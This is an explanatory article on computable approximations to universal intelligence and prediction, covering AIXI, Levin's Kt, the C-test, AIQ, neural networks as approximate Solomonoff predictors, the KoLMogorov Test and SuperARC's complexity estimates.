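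Some uncomputable quantities are further from being computable than others. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI as Hutter originally defined it, with an unlimited future, is not limit computable.

The first is ties. If two actions are equally good, AIXI can take either, but a computer may never find out that they are equal, because two estimates that agree to a thousand decimal places could still differ in the next one.

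The other reason is that the original formula counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while a second gives 0.01 and then the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the original formula, AIXI chooses the second action.

To deal with ties, Leike and Hutter accept any action plan whose expected reward is within a small margin, ε, of the best. They also change the formula so that it counts every reward, including those in futures that end. With both changes, the agent is limit computable on every reference machine. The margin alone isn't enough, because with the original formula even a nearly optimal AIXI isn't limit computable on some reference machines. The margin can also shrink over time, so that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero. In his thesis, Leike also describes a limit-computable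 agent that explores more than AIXI does.

In any situation, a computer can thus keep revising its choice of action until it settles on one that is nearly optimal. But as with K, there is no general way to know when it has run long enough. Computers can therefore approach the ideal of AIXI, but testers still can't use this result to get a number with a known error.

Leike and Hutter also show that a nearly optimal agent is computable if the environment is known, computable and certain to continue forever, and the discounting of later rewards is computable too. The same should hold for a finite list of such environments with fixed weights, because we can treat the list as one larger environment. This is why the target in the one-step example was easy to calculate. A tester who uses a finite list can therefore know the target's value, but the target no longer covers every computable environment.

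### Every predictor fails somewhere

Solomonoff's method eventually predicts every computable sequence, but it is uncomputable. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that no ordinary program can do as well, even with unlimited time, memory and data. For any predictor, there is a binary sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the one the predictor gives after seeing the earlier digits. The predictor is wrong at every step, yet a program only slightly longer than the predictor can compute the sequence. A predictor that gives probabilities does no better than guessing on a similar sequence, in which each digit is the one given the lower probability.

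Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence consists of a million coin tosses followed by zeros forever, a predictor that always answers 0 will make no mistakes after the first million digits. But a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. Otherwise, a program of fewer than n bits could run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence that the predictor would have to learn but always gets wrong.

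Legg shows that predictors with this ability exist and need be only slightly longer than n bits. Once n is large enough, however, it is impossible to prove from a given set of axioms that any particular predictor has the ability. He estimates that this happens when n is around 1,000, for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine. A developer could therefore build an extremely powerful predictor without being able to prove how powerful it is.

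These failures may barely lower a predictor's universal score. If it can learn every sequence with a program of up to 1,000 bits, each sequence it can't learn has a weight below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Since the weights of all sequences add up to no more than 1, the total weight of the sequences it can't learn tends to zero as that limit on program length rises. Systems that can never reach the target may therefore still come as close to it as we like, which makes attainment the least serious of the three problems.

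Legg traces the need for complex predictors to sequences that take an extremely long time to compute. If a program can produce the nth digit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, at least from some point onwards, then one short predictor can learn that sequence and all others like it. But this predictor needs an enormous amount of time. If we limit its time as well, the original argument applies again, because reversing each prediction of a fast predictor takes almost no extra work, so the sequence that defeats it is also fast to compute.

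### Whether uncomputability keeps a test open

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider uncomputability an advantage. They argue that it makes their test open-ended. In their view, researchers have often neglected algorithmic probability because it is uncomputable, even though uncomputability "guarantees open-endedness and optimal solutions".

An uncomputable target can provide a test that no fixed system can master. An endless supply of questions isn't enough, since a tester can keep setting multiplication questions with longer numbers, but one short program answers them all. No program can find the shortest description of every string, because it would also calculate K, the length of that description, which is uncomputable. Legg's argument gives the same result for prediction. No fixed system can therefore master every question about shortest descriptions or prediction.

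The tester has to mark the answers but can't calculate K. If the tester uses a computable estimate of K, a system that reproduces the estimate can get full marks without finding the shortest programs. The test is then no more open-ended than the estimating procedure. The tester could instead compare each answer with the shortest program found so far. This keeps the test open-ended, because someone might beat the record, but the target is now the best performance to date, which is the kind of changing standard that a universal target was supposed to replace.

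The claim about optimal solutions is weaker. Every string has a shortest program on a given machine, even though K is uncomputable and we therefore can't reliably find that program. This makes the test impossible to finish, but it also prevents the tester from measuring how far a system is from finishing.

### Levin's Kt

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a computable relative of K in the 1970s. It adds a charge for running time:

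Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(running time of p) : U(p) = x }

Running time is the number of steps that program p takes on the reference machine U. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the running time counts the same as one extra bit of program length.

This exchange rate comes from universal search, Levin's method of looking for a program that prints x without knowing anything about x. In round k, the computer runs each program of length ℓ for 2^(k − ℓ) steps, so every extra bit halves a program's share of the time. A program that needs τ steps finishes when k reaches ℓ + log₂ τ. Hernández-Orallo explains that the search takes a time of about 2^ℓ × τ, and that Kt minimises the logarithm of this time.

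Suppose the two best programs for a string are a short one that runs slowly and a longer one that runs fast:

| | Length | Running time | Length + log₂ of running time | Search time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, slow program | 20 bits | 2⁴⁰ steps | 60 bits | about 37 years |
| Longer, fast program | 35 bits | 2¹⁰ steps | 45 bits | about 10 hours |

K is 20 bits because it depends only on length. Kt is 45 bits because the longer program's speed more than makes up for its extra 15 bits.

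Kt is computable because the search cuts off every program after a fixed number of steps, so programs that never stop can't stall it. If the computer completes round 44 without finding a program for x, no program for x has a total below 45. When the 35-bit program finishes in round 45, the computer has found the target and proved that no program for x has a lower total. A model whose program has a total of 50 bits therefore has a gap of exactly 5 bits, and a model that returns the 35-bit program provably has no gap. In principle, Kt solves all three problems for this kind of question.

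In practice, the search quickly becomes too long to finish. For a string with a Kt of 100 bits, it would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. Testers therefore usually have to use the lowest total they have found, which is only an upper limit on the target, so the gap they measure is again only a lower bound. The obstacle is now the time the search takes, not a theorem that rules it out.

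Kt is better suited than K to measuring how much work it takes to find and run an explanation, but K is the better measure of how simple the explanation is. In the example, a model that found the 20-bit program would have the shortest possible rule for the string, but its Kt total would be 60 bits, 15 more than that of a model that found the 35-bit program. Solomonoff's method and AIXI both take their weights from program length alone, so their optimality proofs don't automatically apply to weights based on Kt.

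The choice of reference machine can matter more for Kt than for K, because an interpreter adds running time as well as length. If the interpreter squares the number of steps, the slow program in the example needs 2⁸⁰ steps instead of 2⁴⁰, which adds 40 bits to its total in addition to the interpreter's length.

Universal search also starts without any knowledge of the world, whereas people and language models often recognise a pattern they have seen before. A solver that already has the right rule may need only a tiny fraction of the time universal search would take to find it. Hernández-Orallo therefore treats Kt as an upper limit on a problem's difficulty.

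## How were the first computable tests built from the theory?

Kt became part of a working test in 1998, when Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published the C-test. The test-taker sees the beginning of a series of letters and has to supply the next one, as in these two examples:

- a, d, g, j, …
- a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …

The answer to the first is m, because each letter is three places after the one before. The answer to the second is g, because it alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e, g). IQ tests contain many questions like these, but deriving their difficulty from theory was new. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) rate the first series 9 and the second 12.

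### Difficulty in the C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado calculated the difficulty of their questions without test-takers, whereas designers of ordinary tests call a question hard if few people answer it correctly. They generated the letter series with short programs for a very simple computer, which has three registers (memory cells that each hold one letter) and an alphabet in which a follows z. For each series, they searched the possible programs for the one with the lowest Kt total and used that total as the difficulty.

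Each extra symbol in a program multiplies the computation the search needs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* reports that rating a series with a 15-symbol program meant running over 2 trillion programs. At a million programs a second, that takes more than three weeks.

A difficulty rating is of little use if the question has two good answers. Take the series a, b, b, c, c. One simple rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice, the third three times and so on, which makes the next letter c. Another is to write a once and every later letter twice, which makes it d. The programs for these rules are about equally long, so Solomonoff's method would give both answers about the same probability, and marking either one wrong would be arbitrary. The C-test therefore excludes this series. It includes a, b, c, a, because every short program that fits those letters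 continues with b.

Hernández-Orallo calls an item unquestionable if every program that fits the visible letters, and is about as short as the shortest one, gives the same answer. A longer series can make a questionable item unquestionable. For example, a sixth letter would eliminate one of the two rules for a, b, b, c, c.

This requirement also makes the answer less dependent on the choice of reference machine. Suppose every rule that leads to a different answer needs at least ten bits more than the best rule. A new machine that changes each rule's length by less than five bits can't make any of those rules the shortest, so the answer stays the same. A machine that changes lengths by more than that still could, so *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) claims only that the C-test minimised the problem.

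The C-test has a known maximum score. The correct answer to each question is the one that the simplest rules agree on, so an ideal predictor should get every question right. But this maximum applies only to one list of questions, so if two systems answer the whole list correctly, the test can't show which could have answered harder ones.

### Results with people, and a program that passed IQ tests

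People who took the C-test also took a conventional IQ test, and their two scores correlated highly, even though the researchers had worked out the difficulty of the C-test questions from programs alone. The C-test presented its series in much the same way as IQ tests do, which makes the correlation less striking. The result shows that the method produces good IQ questions, but not that those questions measure intelligence in anything other than people.

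Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado had planned to give the test to machines too. But in 2003, Sanghi and Dowe described a fairly simple program that did reasonably well on some common IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explain that the program worked because most IQ questions come in a few formats, such as filling in a missing letter or number. Its programmers had built in methods for those formats, and it could do nothing else.

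Sanghi and Dowe's program took IQ tests, not the C-test, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test has the same weakness. People who are good at letter series tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning, so a high score is informative about a person. We have no reason to expect a program written for letter series to be good at other kinds of reasoning.

### Why a random sample of environments isn't enough

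Predicting letters also leaves out action, which Υ includes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found that a test based on Υ would still measure intelligence poorly if it only drew a random sample of environments, stopped each one after a fixed number of steps and replaced K with Kt.

One difficulty is that the weights heavily favor simple environments. An environment with a one-bit program would make up half the sample, and the 16 or so simplest environments would make up about 95% of it. A brilliant agent that was careless about trivial tasks would therefore get a low score.

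Giving complex environments more weight doesn't solve the problem, because a complex environment can be easy. For example, a building might make the player choose between two doors ten times, with one sequence of choices leading to an intricate puzzle and all the others leading to simple rooms. The program for the building is long because it has to describe the puzzle, but a player who chooses at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the puzzle.

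Many environments are also useless for comparing agents. If the reward is always the same, every agent gets the same score. Such environments have very short programs on many reference machines, so they would come up often.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore allow only environments that meet two conditions. One is that the environment must be reward-sensitive, which means that at every point the agent has at least two courses of action that would bring different total rewards within a set number of steps. Some draughts positions fail this condition because the player will lose whatever they do next. A tester could fix this by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25.

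Reward sensitivity rules out the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, while still allowing irreversible mistakes. But a place where rewards vary only between 0 and 0.001 is nearly as bad as hell and still satisfies the condition, unless the tester also sets a minimum difference between rewards, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention as an option.

An environment must also be balanced. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0. In one of their examples, a robot sees three cells, of which one holds a white ball, one a black ball and one nothing. It presses one of three buttons and gets 1 for the cell with the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. The balls appear in one of four arrangements with equal probability:

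| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | empty | white | black |
| Second arrangement | empty | black | white |
| Third arrangement | white | empty | black |
| Fourth arrangement | white | black | empty |
| **Average reward for always choosing this cell** | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A random robot averages 0, so the environment is balanced. The best policy is to look for the white ball and press its button, which earns 1 every time. Anyone can find this target by inspection because the environment is so small. A robot that always presses the first button has a gap of 0.5 from the target.

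### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapted Kt to measure the complexity of environments. They add the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of its slowest response time over a set number of interactions. A 20-bit program whose slowest response takes 1,024 computational steps has a complexity of 30 bits. The adapted measure is computable, and it makes slow-responding environments less likely to appear in the test.

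The tester still has to decide how complex the environments should be and how long each should last. Even a very intelligent agent may do no better than a random one in a complex environment until it has seen enough to find the pattern, while most agents soon do about as well as they ever will in a simple one. To address this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an anytime test, which adapts the complexity of its environments to the agent's level. The tester can stop it at any point and get an approximate score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

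The final version of the test also takes the agent's speed into account. Otherwise, a program that tried every possibility and took years over each move could count as highly intelligent. But Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that if the score depends on reward per unit of computing time, an agent can do well by making random moves extremely fast. They propose a fixed time budget instead. The agent chooses how much of it to use for practice, then switches irreversibly to an evaluation phase. The score is the average over games completed in that phase, so an agent gains no advantage simply by playing more games.

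### People against Q-learning

A year after the anytime test appeared, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version to 20 people and a machine (*Comparing humans and AI agents*, 2011). The people were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department. The machine ran Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning program that keeps a table of how much reward each action is likely to bring in each situation and updates the table after every step.

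The player moves between cells on a screen along randomly generated connections. Two other figures, Good and Evil, move through the same cells by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. The player gains by landing on Good's cell and loses by landing on Evil's. Neutral symbols represent the two, so the player has to work out which is which. Because all three move at the same time, the player also has to predict where Good will go next.

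Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 steps, for a total of 350 steps. At about four seconds a step, a person needed a little over 20 minutes. The researchers generated 20 such tests and gave each one to a different person and to Q-learning:

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
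| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

People and Q-learning both did clearly better than the 0 expected of a random player, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The experiment was small, with only twenty pairs, but the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from an advantage of about 0.05 for people to one of about 0.09 for Q-learning. People might therefore have been slightly better, but the interval excludes a large human lead.

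The theory did predict which environments would be harder. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed Good and Evil's sequence of actions with an ordinary program and measured the length of the result. Both people and Q-learning earned lower rewards as this length rose. The relationship was stronger for Q-learning, where it was significant at all seven numbers of cells, compared with only two for people.

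Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test wasn't general enough. Rejecting the result because it contradicted what they already believed about people and machines seems to bring back the human reference that a universal test was meant to avoid. But they had other grounds for doubting the test. They hadn't drawn the environments from all computable ones. The environments had at most nine cells, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player, so Q-learning could do well by filling in its table. The researchers had also chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of the same kind.

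People, meanwhile, had little chance to use their strengths. Looking back in 2012, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues noted that the exercises were independent, so nobody could apply what they had learned in one to the next. They also acknowledged that the prototype wasn't an anytime test, because it didn't adapt its complexity to the player. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this prototype as a common scale for people and machines, but only weak evidence against the full 2010 design. It also shows that a test can favour one kind of player even when everyone gets the same environments and scoring.

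### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness stayed closer to Υ. To measure what they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, they used random programs as environments:

1. Draw BF symbols at random until the symbol that ends a program comes up.
2. Run the program as an environment. At each step, it receives the agent's action and returns a reward and an observation.
3. Record the agent's reward over a fixed number of steps.
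4. Repeat this with thousands of programs and average the results.

If N is the number of programs and V(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π collects from the i-th one, then:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ V(π, pᵢ)

The formula no longer includes the weight 2^(−length) because the sampling already applies it, and multiplying by it again would count simplicity twice. In the one-step example with three environments, the programs were one, two and three bits long. Out of 800 random draws, the first should come up about 400 times, the second 200 and the third 100. The other 100 draws produce none of the three and count as zero. An agent that takes action 0 is right in 400 of the 800 draws and scores 0.5, and an agent that takes action 1 is right in 300 and scores 0.375. These equal their Υ scores on machine A.

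The tester therefore never has to calculate K. If several programs produce the same environment, they all contribute to how often it comes up, as they do in algorithmic probability. But the tester knows only the length of the sampled program, not the complexity of the environment, and so can't rate the difficulty of AIQ's questions the way the difficulty of C-test questions is rated.

BF suits this method because it has only eight instructions, and any string of them is a valid program. The instructions move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read, write, and begin or end a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol, so environments could involve chance.

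Some programs never stop, so they discarded any that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. About 90% stayed within the limit, and a higher limit made no measurable difference. They also ran each program twice, the second time with gains and losses reversed, so that a random agent would average 0.

### The agents and their ranking

Legg and Veness compared six agents, using 10,000 programs for all but the last, which needs far more computing. In ascending order of score, they were:

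1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and takes no notice of observations.
3. Q(0), the simplest form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning.
5. HLQ(λ), a version that adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by simulating a limited number of possible futures.

The agents ranked in this order when they had 100,000 steps in each environment. With fewer steps, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The ranking can therefore depend on the length of the test as well as on the reference machine.

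Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI's abilities separately. Its score rose consistently when it simulated more futures before each action. Letting its model consider more of the past seemed to help only up to a point, but the statistical error was too large to be sure. A developer can use this kind of comparison to see which improvements raise an agent's score across thousands of unrelated tasks.

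The relevance of those tasks to intelligence outside the test is harder to judge. BF programs of fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, and many with 30 symbols looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. They accepted that a more complex machine, with something like three-dimensional space and elementary physics, might match the real world better. Schaul and colleagues suggested sampling from a language for describing games instead, so that people would find the tasks meaningful. Either change would make the test more relevant to human concerns, but the tester's idea of what matters would then determine the weights.

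Before SuperARC, only the C-test and interactive variants such as AIQ had used this theory both to generate and to calibrate their questions, as far as Hernández-Orallo knew in 2026.

### A ranking without a ceiling

Legg and Veness did not calculate the target for AIQ, which is the best average score any agent could expect without knowing which program it will face. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100, but the target is below 100 because some environments limit every agent's score. For example, if an environment always gives the same reward, every agent averages 0, because a second run with gains and losses reversed cancels the first.

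That number is computable in principle for a finite list of programs with a time limit. But in their main experiment, an agent had five actions to choose from at each of up to 100,000 steps, which allows 5^100,000 sequences of actions. Even if someone calculated the target, an agent built to reach it could exploit knowledge of which programs are on the list.

Testers can still put a lower limit on some gaps, as they can with the shortest known program for a string. If MC-AIXI beats Freq by a certain number of points, Freq's gap is at least that large, apart from sampling error, but MC-AIXI's gap remains unknown.

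## How close can neural networks come to universal prediction?

Predictors are easier to compare with an ideal than AIQ's agents are, because their guesses don't change the sequence. For some kinds of sequence, researchers can calculate the best possible predictions and compare them with those of a neural network, such as a language model. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. Researchers measure the gap between its predictions and the best possible ones in bits, because predicting a sequence and compressing it are the same task.

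### Prediction as compression

A predictor gives a probability to every symbol that might come next. If it gave probability p to the symbol that actually came, a technique called arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about this many bits:

code length = −log₂ p

A symbol with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, one with 1/4 takes two, and one with 0.97 takes about 0.04. The size of the compressed file is the sum over all the symbols, so better predictions make smaller files. To decompress the file, the receiver runs the same predictor and uses the stored bits to identify the right symbol at each step.

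Suppose a source prints 1 with a probability of 90% and 0 otherwise. A predictor that knows this needs 0.47 bits a digit on average, while one that gives 1 a probability of only 70% needs 0.64. Over 100 digits:

gap = 64 − 47 = 17 bits

Researchers call this excess the regret. The target is 47 bits and not zero, because no predictor can know where the zeros will fall.

Solomonoff's method isn't given the source in advance, but its regret is bounded. A mixture that gives the true source a weight of w assigns every sequence at least w times the probability that the source does, so its code is at most log₂(1/w) bits longer. With a weight of 1/1,000, the code is at most about ten bits longer, whether the sequence has a hundred digits or a billion. The excess per symbol therefore tends to zero, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out.

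Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used language models as compressors in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) says this method beats classical compressors if the size of the compressed file excludes the model. But the receiver needs the whole model to decompress the file, and beating other compressors doesn't show how far the model is from the best possible compressor.

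### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) directly measured the distance from an optimum. They wanted networks to learn Solomonoff's method from examples. If randomly chosen programs generate the training sequences, the best prediction is a weighted vote among the programs that fit the symbols so far, so a network that keeps reducing its code length should approach that vote. They prove that it does if the network can represent the vote and training finds it, but they call these assumptions unrealistic.

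They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on sequences of 256 symbols. One kind was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another was the LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. The sequences came from three sources:

- Markov sources, in which the probability of the next binary digit depends on a varying number of earlier digits
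- fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string
- random programs in a variant of BF, the language behind AIQ

The best possible predictor for the Markov sources is Context Tree Weighting, which averages over all sources of this kind. It still has some regret, because it must learn which source produced the sequence, and that regret is the target for the networks. On 6,000 test sequences, the largest Transformer practically matched it and the largest LSTM came close, but this result holds only for Markov sources.

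Nobody can calculate the ideal code length for sequences generated by the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit on it. They took the program that had generated each sequence, removed redundant instructions and computed a code length from what remained. All the networks beat this limit, although they weren't given the programs. But Solomonoff's method combines every program that prints the sequence, so its code may be much shorter than any one program. The researchers call the limit loose, so a network can beat it and still be far from the optimum.

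Larger networks generally had less regret on all three sources. But when the researchers extended the Markov sequences and the algorithmic tasks to 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed, and the LSTMs did best on the Markov sequences. So a network that matches the optimum at one length has not necessarily learned the optimal method.

The experiment also depends on a reference machine. To avoid wasting time on dull programs, the researchers changed how they drew instructions, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a change keeps the mixture universal, and that the new mixture is exactly what coin tosses would produce on some other universal machine. Selecting the training programs therefore amounts to choosing the reference machine, which changes the target.

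### What a small average gap leaves open

A real network only approximates the ideal mixture. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) bound the extra prediction error this causes. Suppose a network's code for a whole sequence is on average η bits longer than the ideal mixture's. If a tester draws environments with the same weights as in training, the extra error is at most a fixed multiple of η. But in a single environment with weight w, it can be as large as a multiple of η/w. For a universal mixture, this worst case doubles with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program.

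Their proof builds a predictor that fails in this way. It replaces the 10,000 predictions after a rare opening, which the mixture produces once in a million sequences, with coin-toss guesses. Each guess adds at most one bit to the code, so the average code length grows by at most 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always starts with this opening, the predictor always makes coin-toss guesses for those 10,000 steps.

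The theorem shows that a good average can't rule out such predictors, but not that training produces them. A small gap is therefore limited evidence of generality, since a system could come very close to a universal target and still fail badly at a rare task. Li and Teng also show that the danger is moderate if no environment has much more weight in the test than it had in training.

### The KoLMogorov Test

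Yoran and colleagues ask models for a program instead of probabilities. One of their examples is a list of 74 numbers made up mostly of steady runs, such as 110, 113, 116. Stored directly, the list takes 592 bits, and the standard compressor gzip makes it longer. A language model with arithmetic coding needs 416 bits, because it uses about 11 bits when a new run starts and can still use 2 bits for a number that continues a run. A short program needs 320 bits, since one line of 21 to 24 bits encodes a whole run. These totals exclude the size of the language model and of the software that runs the program.

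The test uses 128-byte pieces of real audio, text and DNA, along with synthetic sequences from random programs in a small language designed for the purpose. A program fails if it prints the wrong sequence or runs for more than five seconds. Besides general-purpose models, the researchers tested SeqCoder, which they had trained on a million pairs of synthetic programs and sequences:

| | Correct programs, real data | Correct programs, synthetic data | Length of correct synthetic programs (gzip = 1) |
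|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5–35.6% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4–83.8% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder 8B | 0.1% or less | 92.5% | 0.56 |

Even the correct answers from the general models contained little compression. The researchers read 25 correct programs from Llama and GPT-4o for each kind of data. On real data, more than 95% spelled out the input in some form, compared with 20% on synthetic data. GPT-4o's score of 83.8% on one of the audio formats therefore mostly measures accurate copying.

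SeqCoder's programs were only slightly more than half as long as gzip's output, but it had an advantage because it wrote in the language that had generated the sequences, and the researchers measured its programs with a code made for that language. It had learned one reference machine very well, but this barely helped it with real data.

Running code didn't help much either. When the researchers showed a smaller SeqCoder the result of each line as it wrote, its accuracy on 64-byte synthetic sequences fell from 86.6% to 75.9%, and its accuracy on audio rose only slightly. They suggest that the model had trained only on correct programs, so it never learned to repair a faulty one. GPT-4o and Llama date from 2024 and answered without running any code, so their scores are poor evidence about newer systems that write a program, run it and fix the mistakes.

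### Do language models approximate Solomonoff's method?

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models may already roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, because they can learn a new task from a few examples. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) disagree in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Zenil and Ozelim also helped create SuperARC.

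Compression is lossy when some of the original can't be recovered. A model is a lossy store of its training text because it can't reproduce most of that text word for word. But compression that uses a model with arithmetic coding is lossless, since decoding restores every symbol.

Their main argument is mathematical. If P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the model's, then:

average code length = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

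H(P) is the shortest average code length that the data allow, and D(P‖Q) is the model's excess over that length, which is zero only when Q equals P. Training therefore rewards a model for matching its data, and nothing in the formula favours short programs. This theorem shows that next-symbol training doesn't by itself turn a model into a Solomonoff predictor, but it leaves open whether the data can. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks with the same formula, and these networks could learn to favour short programs because short programs had produced much of the data. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and also that a network might learn such a method internally.

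Other theorems connect training with program length, but only under strong conditions. Wan and Mei turned a language model into a family of programs whose total weight is a lower bound on algorithmic probability. This bound rises as the model improves, but Zenil and colleagues point out that it need not reach the algorithmic probability, and that Wan and Mei's later version assumes it is already close. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds a penalty for large parameters to the training objective. It states that, in the limit of infinitely complex tasks, the best network under this objective compresses almost as well, in relative terms, as the best combination of program and leftover data. For the result to apply, training would have to find that network, and the penalty's strength depends on the ideal code length, which nobody can compute in general.

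Zenil and colleagues also measured how well 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They recorded the probability each model gave to each next digit and compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this counting rule a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits of each model's worst sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

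The 3.32 bits follow from the researchers' chosen weight of 0.10. Solomonoff's method would instead weight the counting rule by the length of its program, and with a 13-bit program the method could fall 13 bits behind. Three models that the researchers followed for 256 digits settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture with a smaller weight would. Three others kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against the approximation, although 256 digits are too few to rule out a higher limit.

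The researchers ignored any probability that a model gave to symbols other than the three digits, which in one case was up to 83% of the total. Their results also depended on how they presented the digits. In one family, larger models seemed to behave more like a mixture that favours short programs, but much of this trend vanished when a space followed each digit. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they did not establish an effect of size in either direction.

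Grau-Moya and colleagues averaged over sequences like the ones in training, while Zenil and colleagues looked for each model's worst sequence. Their results are compatible because, under Li and Teng's theorem, a predictor can be nearly optimal on average and still perform terribly on its worst sequence.

In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues showed several predictors the first 16 digits of a binary sequence and asked for the next 64. A small Transformer trained only on those 16 digits got 54% right. Averaging over all the rules that fitted the digits got 75%, but this method started with a list of 11,250 rules that included the right one, which the Transformer didn't have. Giving shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff's method does, lowered the score to 65%, so the advantage came from the list, not from preferring simple rules.

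### Reasoning models and universal search

Many language models now write intermediate steps before they answer. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) compare this with Levin's universal search. They consider only tasks whose answers can be checked, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. With enough time, a system can solve any such task by trying every possible answer, so learning matters only because it saves time.

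If the best program for a task is 40 bits long, universal search may take 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as long as that program takes to run. If experience with other tasks lets the system describe the same program in 15 bits, the factor falls to 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, and the search is 2²⁵ times faster. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution, which is 25 bits in this example.

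Another of their theorems shows that this logarithm can't exceed the complexity of the process that generates the data and tasks. The solver would therefore learn nothing from programs drawn at random with Solomonoff's weights. This is consistent with the experiment with random programs, because Achille and Soatto's solver has universal search built in, whereas a network has to learn everything from its data.

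They also derive a formula for how the speed-up grows with the amount of training data. The formula depends on the assumption that the information shared by two stretches of human text keeps growing as a power of their length, and it has no support if that assumption is wrong.

Achille and Soatto warn that a huge model with unlimited time could solve everything by brute force and learn nothing it could reuse, so they would measure success per unit of time or computation. Their results don't cover ordinary prediction, because a checker can confirm that a program prints the digits seen so far but not that its next digit is right.

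Zenil and colleagues measured the probability a model gave each digit before it could write any reasoning or use a tool, so their results don't show how well it would predict with those aids. Hernández-Orallo notes that a Transformer can't carry out every computation in a single pass, but can if it keeps writing and rereading its own output without limit. Zenil and colleagues say that a model that fails their test could still be useful inside a larger system that searches for programs, and they no longer count two leading recent systems, Fable and Astra, as purely statistical models. A system that runs code can try short programs first and discard those that don't fit the data, which is a time-limited version of Solomonoff's method. How close such a system comes to the ideal depends on its tools and running time as well as on the model.

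## How did SuperARC set its universal target, and how far below it did language models score?

Researchers can search for short programs before a test begins by running a huge number of small programs and recording what each one prints in a table. If a test string is in the table, they already have programs that print it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues built SuperARC around such a table. They use it to rank strings by complexity, mark the models' answers and represent the ideal system that the models should match.

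Hector Zenil, who led the work, assumes in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that a superintelligent system would be "flawless" at picking out the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable. The researchers therefore set the universal target at 1.000 on SuperARC's main scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The best of the 28 language models in their ranking scored 0.042, which is 0.958 below the target.

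### CTM and BDM

The Coding Theorem Method, or CTM, estimates a string's Kolmogorov complexity by counting outputs:

1. Take every Turing machine with at most a few internal states and start it on a blank tape.
2. Discard the machines that never stop. For machines this small, mathematicians know the largest number of steps that any of them can take before stopping, so a machine that passes this limit will run forever.
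3. Work out what share of the remaining machines print the string x.
4. Convert this share into bits.

CTM(x) = −log₂(share of machines that print x)

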